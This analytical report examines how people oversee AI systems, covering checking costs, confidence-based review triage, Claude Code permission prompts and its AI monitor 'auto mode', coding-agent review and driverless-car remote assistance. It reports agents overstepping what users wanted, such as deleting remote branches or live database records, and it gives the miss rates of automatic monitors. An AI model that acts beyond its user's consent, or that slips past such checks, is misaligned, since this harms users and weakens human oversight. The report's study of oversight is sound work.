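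Suppose, for simplicity, that an AI system is wrong 20% of the time, each uncaught mistake wastes 10 minutes of the user's time, and a check catches every mistake. A check then saves 2 minutes on average, so it is worth doing only if it takes less than that. If the system improves until it is wrong 2% of the time, a check saves only 12 seconds on average. Checking therefore has to get faster as the AI improves, or people will stop doing it. The calculation counts only the user's own losses, so the user may check less than they should when a mistake would mainly hurt somebody else.

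Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so these people could check the suggestion by following the route.

In the first experiment, the highlighted route reduced overreliance only in the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. It made no difference in small mazes, as the researchers had predicted, because people could easily find the way out themselves. They had expected it to help in medium-sized mazes too, but it didn't. Later experiments also supported the theory. Overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to follow, and fell when people earned more for a correct answer.

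Explanations work unusually well for mazes, because a route is hard to find but easy to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help only as far as they let a person verify the answer, and that most tasks are hard to verify whatever the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of a question about a passage, where reading the AI's explanation can take about as much effort as reading the passage.

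This account can explain the mixed results with AI agents. A link from a ticket price to the page it came from makes that price easier to check, but it does little to help someone find out whether the agent overlooked a better source. To be sure, they would have to do their own search, which is most of the work they had hoped to avoid.

The same reasoning may explain how experienced developers supervise agents. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 who used spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), developers may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts can be reasonable when full review takes too long, but they miss the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*.

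Designers can also make people think harder, for example by delaying the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures made people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. Forcing people to think harder improves accuracy but takes more of their attention, so it would make an advisory tool safer and harder to sell.

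### Three months of reviewing conversations

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour, but *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study. Eight university tutors oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week and say how the assistant should have behaved. Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant. If each interaction was a separate conversation, tutors who each reviewed the minimum of five a week would have covered about a fifth of them over 12 weeks.

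After six weeks, the tutors complained mainly that the work was repetitive and that they couldn't tell whether it achieved anything. They did not find the workload excessive. One said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because tutors are there to help students. The researchers then added five features to the interface and revised the assistant's instructions once, based on the tutors' feedback.

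Two of the new features worked well. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to review, for example by length, so they could concentrate on the more interesting ones. A discussion page let them share conversations with each other, which some had already been doing through private channels. Tutors also welcomed an inbox with comments on their feedback, but wanted the comments more often. They saved conversations with a button and messaged students less often than they used the other features.

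The interface could not give the tutors' work a visible effect, because the lecturer wanted to establish the quality of their feedback before letting it change what students saw. Their feedback altered the assistant only once. The interface also could not settle what standard the tutors were supposed to enforce. They disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and one noticed having judged similar behaviour in opposite ways in two conversations. A better display can show reviewers where they disagree, but Faas and colleagues argue that someone in charge has to choose the standard.

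The study measured how the tutors felt about the work, not whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes or spent less time per conversation. The tutors also had only about three weeks with the new interface, at the busiest time of the semester. Still, an hour-long experiment probably would not have revealed the problem they cared about most, which was seeing no result from their checking. People in that position have less reason to keep checking carefully, however good the display is.

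### Choosing which answers to check

An organisation can also save attention by reviewing only some of an agent's answers. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate computers found that the method had more effect on how often users encountered problematic actions than on how well they corrected them. If so, choosing which actions people see may matter more than helping people correct them.

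*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human review different agents need. The agents answered questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated how confident they were. Answers below a confidence threshold went to a human reviewer, and the rest were accepted without review. For each agent, the researchers used 375 cases to choose the threshold that needed the least review, then tested it on another 375. An agent qualified if the researchers could be 95% confident that the final answers would be right at least 76% of the time.

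| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a reviewer | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated accuracy with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the right one has the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Across the 16 agents in the study, this ability was almost unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of −0.12), so a more accurate agent won't necessarily need less supervision.

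Even 68% is not far above chance, which leaves plenty of room for better confidence estimates to reduce review. Some of the unnecessary review came from having too few usable thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and only reviewing everything met the requirement. Qwen 3.7 Plus was the best at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but it needed 61.9% review because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target.

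As with any triage filter, the saving comes from letting some answers skip review, in this case 70.4% of Sonnet 5's. An advisory tool could use the same confidence scores only to show a clinician which answers to read most closely.

The results also depend on the reviewers' accuracy, which Xue, Chatrath and Zhu did not test in *Introducing READY*. They assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right, so no system could exceed 90% overall, however much review it had. They list this limit among their main findings. They also report that a target of about 85% pushes every agent to full review. This follows directly from the set-up, because the method adds a safety margin of five percentage points when it chooses the threshold, which raises an 85% target to the assumed 90%.

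The gap between the two agents would matter more if reviewers were less reliable. Sonnet 5 would still meet the 76% target if reviewers got only 68% of their cases right, while GPT-5.4 would need them to get 81% right. In Grunde-McLaughlin's final study, people judged 73% to 77% of answers correctly, though the tasks were very different. Reviewers that accurate would be good enough for Sonnet 5 but not for GPT-5.4.

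## What records from coding agents and driverless cars show

The companies that sell coding agents have logs of how developers behave after months of supervising an agent on their own projects, something hour-long experiments can't show. Some now publish figures from these logs.

### Permission prompts

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. In its manual mode, before it runs a command or changes a file, it shows the developer a *permission prompt* describing the action and waits for approval. The action might be running the project's tests, installing a package or deleting a folder.

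Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but infers from the 97% that many users approve prompts without reading them.

Like a hospital's override rate, the approval rate alone can't show this. If 1% of commands were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99%.

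Users' settings are better evidence of what they think of the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. These users have stopped supervising individual commands, and the 97% leaves them out because it covers only the prompts that still appear.

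Each prompt takes little time to answer, but Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds a day. A developer who gets 100 and spends five seconds on each would spend about 8 minutes a day answering them, or about 33 minutes if she also needs 15 seconds after each one to get back to what she was doing. The agent does nothing until she answers, so a prompt that appears while she is at lunch can hold up the work for an hour.

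The contrast with plans may not mean that people pay attention when a request comes in the right form, because plans and commands differ in much more than form. A plan concerns what the developer wants, which she knows better than the agent does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. A developer may also reject a plan because she prefers another, but she rarely has a reason to refuse a harmless command.

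Plans are therefore worth checking, but checking them can't replace checking commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of incidents. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a project. The agent tried to delete branches from the remote server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A plan that said "clean up old branches" would have looked fine to someone checking it.

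### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did no damage.)

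The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through *auto mode*, in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look harmful. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who read them least carefully. Fatigue was the smaller problem, because testers would still have approved about five out of six dangerous commands if they had stayed as alert as they were early on. Shorter shifts or fewer prompts might have helped Turan's simulated reviewer, but they would have done much less for these testers.

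The experiment also showed that human review added little to an automatic check. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Using both would therefore have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. People and software apparently found the same commands hard to recognise, which makes a human reviewer less likely to catch what a filter lets through.

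As with the laboratory experiments on monitoring, developers at work could do better than testers because they have more at stake, or worse because they meet danger less often. A tester who noticed the dangerous command might reasonably have thought that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting.

How often auto mode blocks harmless commands also matters, because a check that blocked every command would have caught every dangerous one. In earlier tests, Anthropic ran auto mode on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer, erring towards blocking, and a slower model then reasons about whatever the filter has flagged. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, so the second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms.

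The second stage also let more harm through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the full system missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the fast filter alone. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the system had identified the danger but misclassified the user's instructions as consent to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" may not have agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows what they meant, so even a stronger model may need to ask them.

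In the comparison, people saw an ordinary permission prompt. Anthropic did not test a better one, such as a prompt that said plainly that the command would permanently delete a shared database. Nor did it show testers the automatic check's opinion and let them decide. The result is strong evidence against frequent, terse prompts, but not against advisory design in general. Anthropic replaced the human reviewer with an automatic one.

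When auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job, and the developer never hears about the block. The developer has to step in if the system blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions have included at least one block.

### Output and harm in ordinary use

Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and small teams. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, developers who use auto mode produce about 25% more *pull requests* (sets of proposed changes to a program). But these developers, or their employers, chose auto mode while it was still optional. Keen users of AI may adopt new features early and also produce more code, so the 25% figure is not a reliable estimate of auto mode's effect on other developers.

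Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It had an AI model grade the damage done in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, all from users who had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

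This fits the experiment, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then appear in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. People may also choose manual approval for riskier work. A fair comparison would need the flagging rate in each mode and a way to match the tasks.

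Anthropic sells Claude Code and makes more money when agents run for longer, so it has an interest in these results. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day. But he notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes letting the public see how well AI developers oversee their agents, and plans to give outside evaluators access to verify such figures.

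Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves, rather than use auto mode, when the agent is making high-stakes changes to live systems. It had earlier called the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action. By its own account, then, auto mode mainly helps people who were paying little attention before the switch.

### From approving commands to reviewing code

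People still review the work of agents that run without prompts. Adobe's engineers use auto mode to build and check web pages, then get finished pull requests to review. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents work overnight and have pull requests ready by morning. The developer makes one larger decision at the end instead of many small ones during the work. She can choose when to make it, but she has more to read, and more of it at once.

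If auto mode really raises output by 25%, it also gives reviewers more to read. Suppose a developer produces eight pull requests a week and a colleague takes 30 minutes to review each. A 25% increase would add two pull requests and take another hour of the colleague's time each week, which would offset some of the time the developer saved on prompts.

The growth can be much larger than that. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Lyu and colleagues in which one developer reported that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines of code before coding agents to between 10,000 and 20,000 afterwards. Reading 15,000 lines at 400 lines an hour would take almost a full working week. Another developer in the study said pull requests had piled up because the agents wrote code faster than people could review it.

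*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that a firm can push much more code through without an obvious fall in quality. But somebody has to notice a fault before the firm can reverse the change, so less careful review could also keep that share down.

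Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Amdahl's law would give a gap of this size if coding had taken up a little over a third of the time needed for a release. Review may now be delaying releases, but so may testing, deciding what to build and waiting for customer demand. The gap is therefore only an upper limit on the delay due to review.

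### How developers spend their oversight

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were weaker than they are now. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Much of the supervision happened before the agent did anything. Some developers wrote standing instructions or listed things the agent must never delete. Many worked out a plan with the agent and broke the job into small pieces, partly to make the result easier to check. One developer sometimes wrote the central part of the code himself and gave it to the agent as a starting point. Approval logs and review times leave out this work, so they understate the attention that supervising an agent takes.

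Developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When an agent went off course, correcting it mid-task often failed, and one participant preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. A live display of the agent's reasoning may therefore be less useful than it sounds, at least for the short tasks these developers delegated.

Most of the supervision they described came at the end. They found an agent's code harder to review than their own because they had not thought it through by writing it themselves. One spent a long time working out where to make a tiny change, something like a font size. They also had more to read after each correction, since the agent might have altered other parts of the program while fixing the fault.

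The developers matched their effort to the stakes. One who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on him to know exactly what it did. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration. This is sensible, but Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that people checked less when they knew less. Several trusted the agent most when it used a programming language or library that was new to them, where they were least able to notice a mistake.

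### "An army of Claudes"

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its own workforce, concluded that human attention now limits how much the company's agents produce. By August 2026, the agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

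Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, according to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Taken literally, this means sessions would finish five times as fast if people answered instantly. But the figure's meaning depends on how the study counted waiting, which Quiroz-Gutierrez does not explain. An agent that finishes at 6 p.m. and gets its next instruction at 9 a.m. the next day has waited 15 hours without taking up anyone's attention.

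The meaning of the six-to-one ratio also depends on whether waiting time is counted. If the six hours include waiting, the agents were busy for only about 1.2 of them. If the six hours are all busy time, sessions would have been open for 30 hours for every hour an employee worked, unless many sessions ran several agents at once.

More waiting also doesn't necessarily mean that supervision has become harder. Suppose an agent works for a minute and its user then takes a minute to reply. The agent is idle half the time. If a new model does the same work in 15 seconds, the agent is idle 80% of the time, even though the user's work hasn't changed. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, adds that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent needs no salary, so the loss is the delay to its work, which is large if a customer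 is waiting and close to zero if nobody needs the result for days.

Short runs make it hard to use the waiting time well. The median Claude Code run lasted about 45 seconds in an earlier Anthropic study, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. If the user needs another 45 seconds to read the result and reply, she can keep only two agents busy by the fan-out formula. The longest runs, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A 45-minute run leaves time for other work, but checking its result will usually take much longer than 45 seconds.

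Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long it would take employees to read everything their agents wrote. They assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein relays the results by department:

| Department | Hours a week to read all agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
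| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The last figure is equivalent to more than six million words a week for each person, and an engineer who did nothing but read would get through less than a tenth of that. By this estimate, engineers can't supervise agents by reading all their output. They don't need to, just as nobody needs to read all the machine code that a compiler produces. In marketing, reading everything would be possible but would take a lot of time, and a summary that people could trust would save most of it.

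Employees have responded with what the study calls *meta-work*, such as writing specifications for groups of agents, setting agents to review other agents, and building monitors. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026). Because these are shares of sessions, they don't show how much of their time employees spend managing agents. Some meta-work also saves attention later. An engineer may spend a day building an agent to sort requests from other agents and then avoid hundreds of interruptions.

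The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. The company's rapid growth could explain part of the increase, but meeting time rose 16% even among technical staff who manage nobody. If agents implement more of the work, people have more decisions to settle with each other, and no display of an agent's work would make those conversations unnecessary.

Some of the demand on attention comes from badly designed requests. One engineer complained that agents announce trivial problems as urgently as serious ones. Hochstein connects this to a paper in which Gary Klein, David Woods and others argued more than twenty years ago that automated teammates need to keep track of what people are doing and trying to achieve. Horvitz's rule for email alerts addresses the same problem. With better-designed requests, the engineer would still have to deal with the serious ones but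 could find them sooner.

Engineers seem to have produced more in return for the extra supervision. They were making about five times as many *commits* (saved changes to the code) as in December 2025. Better models and pressure to work faster could explain some of this, so the researchers also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who kept their old tools. Output jumped after adoption, and engineers removed or reversed code written by agents at the same rate as code written by hand. But commits are a poor measure of useful work, because an agent can split one change into many commits. Anthropic also has the best models and unusually strong reasons to use them, so other firms may find the trade-off between supervision and output less favourable.

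### Who checks the automatic reviewers

Ferris and Bonilla studied an operator who had no formal training in software engineering and could not review code. The operator used coding agents to build a working system for a healthcare practice, with scheduling, payroll and help with taking notes. One agent wrote the code and another reviewed it. The operator tried each change on a private copy of the system, then decided whether to release it.

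This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a booking page behaved correctly, but problems arose with things she had to take on trust. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and nobody was warned. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so a check that never ran did not count as a failure. In the worst incident, a monitor wrongly classified a long job as a breakdown and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service.

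Each automatic reviewer therefore gave the operator something new to supervise. She no longer had to understand the code, but she had to know what each check covered and how much its result proved. She learned to test the checks by deliberately causing a failure and seeing whether they detected it. This also took attention, but she could do it once per check instead of once per change.

This is one case, described by an operator who helped create the arrangement. The reviewing agents also came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same kinds of faults. The study can't show how many faults got through.

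The most reliable protection in this case was file permissions, which needed no reviewer and kept the coding agents out of patients' data however badly they behaved. Willison similarly wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic calls this isolation safe but says it takes a lot of maintenance, since somebody has to configure each new capability and many tasks need network access. Isolation saves attention on every action, but it takes work to set up and prevents the agent from doing some jobs.

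### Cars with and without a driver

The contrast between the two kinds of automation is sharper in cars. A driver-assistance system can steer, brake and follow a lane, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and take over at once if it fails. An hour's journey therefore takes an hour of her attention, even if nothing goes wrong. She may find the journey more comfortable, but she can't safely read a report on the way. Improving the system doesn't reduce the attention it requires until it can drive without her supervision. Until then, rarer failures make watching the road duller and harder to keep up.

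A driverless taxi removes that job completely, so the passenger can sleep. When one of Waymo's cars meets something it can't interpret, such as an oddly placed set of traffic cones, it can ask a remote assistant, who looks through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a route. The car keeps control of the driving, so the assistant is closer to an adviser than a driver. Advisory AI has these roles reversed, with the machine advising a person who decides.

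One assistant can serve many cars because a stuck car can usually wait. If each car needed one minute of help per hour on the road, one person could in theory look after about 60 cars, whereas a driver-assistance system needs one person per car however rarely it fails. The real number would be lower because requests come in bunches. A power cut that put out a city's traffic lights could leave hundreds of cars needing help within minutes, and a firm would need spare staff or have to leave cars standing in the road.

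Remote assistance saves a lot of human time even with generous staffing. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). If a ride lasts 15 minutes on average, human drivers would spend about 125,000 hours a week on them. At one minute of help per hour of driving, remote assistants would spend about 2,100. Even with ten times as much help, they would spend only a sixth of the time drivers would.

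Safety has not suffered overall. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had. But other people have taken on some of the supervision, and a count of remote assistants leaves out their work. In November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Police officers had to deal with the cars at the scene, the state had to decide how to respond, and Waymo paused freeway rides across the country.

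Autonomous cars and coding agents have mainly removed supervision that had to keep pace with the machine, such as watching each second of road or answering each prompt. They have created work that people can more often schedule, share and do for many machines at once, such as reviewing finished code, testing monitors and helping a stranded car. This works only if the machine can stop safely or someone can undo what it did. A car can pull over more easily on a quiet street than on a freeway, and a developer can reverse a pull request but not the deletion of a database with no backup.

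## Whether supervision design has been neglected, and how to test it

People may spend so much time supervising AI because developers have put too little effort into reducing that time. Developers have neglected supervision design only if another dollar spent on it would do more for their customers than another dollar spent on autonomy. Low spending wouldn't prove neglect, since firms also spend little on work that yields little. Economists have worked out how such neglect could arise and last even when everyone acts sensibly.

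### How an early lead can last

The best-known example is the keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David describes how Christopher Sholes, an inventor of the typewriter, rearranged the keys to stop the metal typebars from jamming. By the 1890s better machines no longer needed this arrangement, but typists had learned to touch-type on it. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. Rival manufacturers switched to QWERTY because they could change their keys cheaply, while typists could not easily retrain.

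In the 1940s, US Navy experiments indicated that the rival Dvorak keyboard layout would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. Ordinary employers still had little reason to pay for the retraining, because a retrained typist could take the skill to another firm.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives a general model of this kind of story. In the model, each technology improves as more people adopt it, so a few chance early decisions can lock an economy into a technology that may not be the best. David adds that a system can win merely because buyers expect it to.

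Something similar could happen with AI. A software firm that builds its tests, permissions and training around agents that work alone will find the next autonomous agent easier to adopt, while a better advisory tool would require the firm's developers to learn new habits. If investors also expect autonomous agents to become dominant, they will fund them, which makes that outcome more likely.

But a design's success doesn't show that a better one lost. David says his story can't establish how often this happens. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that QWERTY and its foreign versions were efficient adaptations to their users' needs. Autonomous agents may likewise be popular because they are better.

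*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces that influence what inventors choose to work on. The price effect encourages inventions that make better use of scarce resources, and the market size effect encourages inventions that use abundant ones. Human attention is scarce compared with computing, so the price effect favours tools that get more out of each minute of attention, while the market size effect favours systems that run on computing alone.

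*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) applied the idea to clean and dirty energy. In the model, researchers build on earlier inventions, and each success improves a machine by a fixed percentage. A 10% improvement therefore adds 10 units to a technology that produces 100, but only 5 to one that produces 50. The leading technology attracts more research and pulls further ahead. If the two are close substitutes, temporary taxes and subsidies can redirect research until the weaker technology attracts it without help. Delaying these policies widens the gap and makes the switch slower.

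Some evidence from the car industry fits the model. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion and his co-authors studied patents in 80 countries and found that firms' past inventions influenced whether they later invented clean or dirty engines, but that higher fuel prices moved them towards clean ones.

If the same holds for AI, a few years of funding for supervision design might be enough to make advisory tools competitive. But the energy model assumes that research can keep improving either technology. If understanding a decision takes some minimum time, research on supervision will eventually stop yielding improvements, and the effect of a temporary subsidy won't last.

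### What developers measure

Benchmarks are a good place to look for neglect of supervision design, because developers compete on them. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) surveys benchmarks for agents that do office, software and professional work. It sorts their performance scores into three kinds: whether the agent completed the task, how its work compares with other work, and totals that give some tasks or requirements more weight. None of these measures the time a person spends checking the agent's work.

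One benchmark, CentaurBench, scores models on the guidance they give as well as on how well they work alone. But the guidance goes to a weaker AI model and other AI models judge the result, so a model could score well by writing advice that a busy person wouldn't have time to read.

Xu and colleagues describe two exceptions. One is READY, the study that measured how much human review each agent needed to reach a set standard. The other is a position paper on "agentic ROI", which argues that an agent's value depends partly on the time its users spend describing, checking and revising the work.

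The lack of data on human time also limits later research. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), another survey, found that most public leaderboards rank agents by a single outcome score. Its own analysis covers task success, running time, timeouts and computing use because developers publish these figures most consistently.

Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, put numbers on the imbalance. They reviewed 84 papers on evaluating agents, published between January 2023 and April 2025:

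| What the papers measured | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Technical performance | 83% |
| Human factors, such as trust and usability | 30% |
| Both | 15% |
| Any change over time | 5% |

These figures are approximate. The paper also reports that 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers measured technical performance. The overall share of 83% can't be lower than both if every paper belongs to one group or the other. The 30% probably overstates how much attention supervision time gets, since a survey of users' trust would count as a human factor. The sample also leaves out whatever companies measure privately.

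The minutes left out may be a large part of the time a user spends on an agent. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study of Cocoa, an agent that shares its work with the user, in which people spent more time inspecting its output than on any other kind of interaction.

Even research on the human contribution can leave out human time. *From Tasks to Turns* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined what a single human instruction adds to an agent's work. The researchers restarted the agent from points before and after the instruction, then compared the quality of the final result and the amount of computing still needed. In 409 of 506 comparisons from real users' sessions, the quality was the same from both points, but the computing needed could rise or fall. The method carefully measures how an instruction affects the agent's work, but it doesn't show how long the person took to work out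 the instruction.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports that agent developers mostly judge success by speed, accuracy and throughput. Anthropic also measures attention, but it responded to its figures on permission prompts by automating most approvals. So a company can take the demand on people's attention seriously and still invest in autonomy.

### Who pays for poor design

Hospitals and their software suppliers have reasons to send too many alerts. If a supplier leaves out a warning and a patient comes to harm, the omission is easy to identify, whereas useless warnings waste clinicians' time at no loss to the supplier. The managers who buy the software don't have to close the alerts either. These incentives could explain why unnecessary alerts at Vanderbilt remained until volunteers dealt with them. However, there seems to be no good measure of how much over-warning comes from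 fear of blame rather than from the difficulty of telling useful alerts from useless ones.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, argue more broadly that firms underinvest in AI that makes workers' skills more valuable. Managers may prefer automation because it weakens the bargaining position of well-paid specialists, even if it makes the firm less productive overall. The leading AI companies have built their businesses around selling automation, and start-ups that depend on those companies have reason to follow them. Workers may also resist tools that require new skills.

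Their own examples include an AI search tool at the US patent office that answers queries in seconds, instead of the hours the old search took. By June 2024, almost 80% of patent examiners had used at least one AI search feature. Public agencies can evidently pay for advisory design when they want it, though these figures don't show how much faster or better the examiners' decisions became.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson admit that there are no authoritative estimates of how AI investment is split between automating work and helping workers. They also acknowledge that firms may avoid AI that helps workers because it is less feasible or less profitable. Helping workers, in their sense, is also different from advising them. In one of their hypothetical examples, an AI system guides an untrained person step by step through an aircraft repair. A person still does the work, but the system makes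 a trained mechanic's expertise less valuable.

There also seem to be no public figures on how much AI companies spend on supervision design. Such figures would be hard to interpret, because a model that explains itself more clearly may also work better alone. The benchmark evidence shows that researchers rarely measure attention. This makes it more likely that supervision design has been neglected, but it can't show how much time better design would save.

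### The case for ending routine review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that people should stop reviewing routine code. He writes that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and that a proposed change often waits more than a day for a response. Review is supposed to find defects, enforce standards, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of changes. Monperrus thinks AI agents can now do all four more cheaply.

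He thinks the usual compromise, in which AI writes the code and people review it, is a dead end. People can't easily find subtle errors in hundreds of plausible lines, so they approve code that looks right and passes its tests. Faster agents also produce more code, which lengthens the review queue.

Monperrus's proposal is a triage filter. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and code that a named person must legally answer for. Agents would handle the rest and refer uncertain cases to people.

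Monperrus claims that human review is no longer worth the time it takes, but he doesn't say how often a person catches faults that the agents missed. Suppose a review takes 30 minutes and repairing a missed fault takes 10 hours. Human review then saves time only if, in more than one change in 20, it catches a fault that the agents missed. Monperrus presents no new experiment, and his evidence that agents review well doesn't show how many of their misses a person would catch.

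Monperrus's case is weakest on how the team learns about the program. An agent can explain every change, but the team won't understand the program better unless people read the explanations. He concedes that teams may need mentoring and pair programming to replace the conversations that review used to prompt, but both take attention too.

### The case for designing around the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi agree that human review often fails, but they blame the way companies build and use agents. Agents produce more than people can follow, in a form that suits the agents' processing. Long use of AI may also weaken the knowledge and judgement people need to supervise it.

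They add that poor review could make future agents harder to supervise. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, the agent will learn to produce fluent summaries that discourage scrutiny. This danger is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it.

Some of their remedies would save attention. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, while software checks whatever doesn't need human judgement. Other remedies would use more attention. Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's, look for errors planted to test them, take compulsory breaks, and regularly do the work without AI. Improving supervision is therefore a different goal from reducing the attention it takes, and a firm that adopted every remedy might find autonomous agents even more tempting.

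Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi accept that better tools are necessary but not enough. A clear display can't help someone who no longer understands the work, or whose employer rewards only how much they produce. If they are right, an experiment that changes only the interface will underestimate what good supervision can achieve.

### How each side could answer the other

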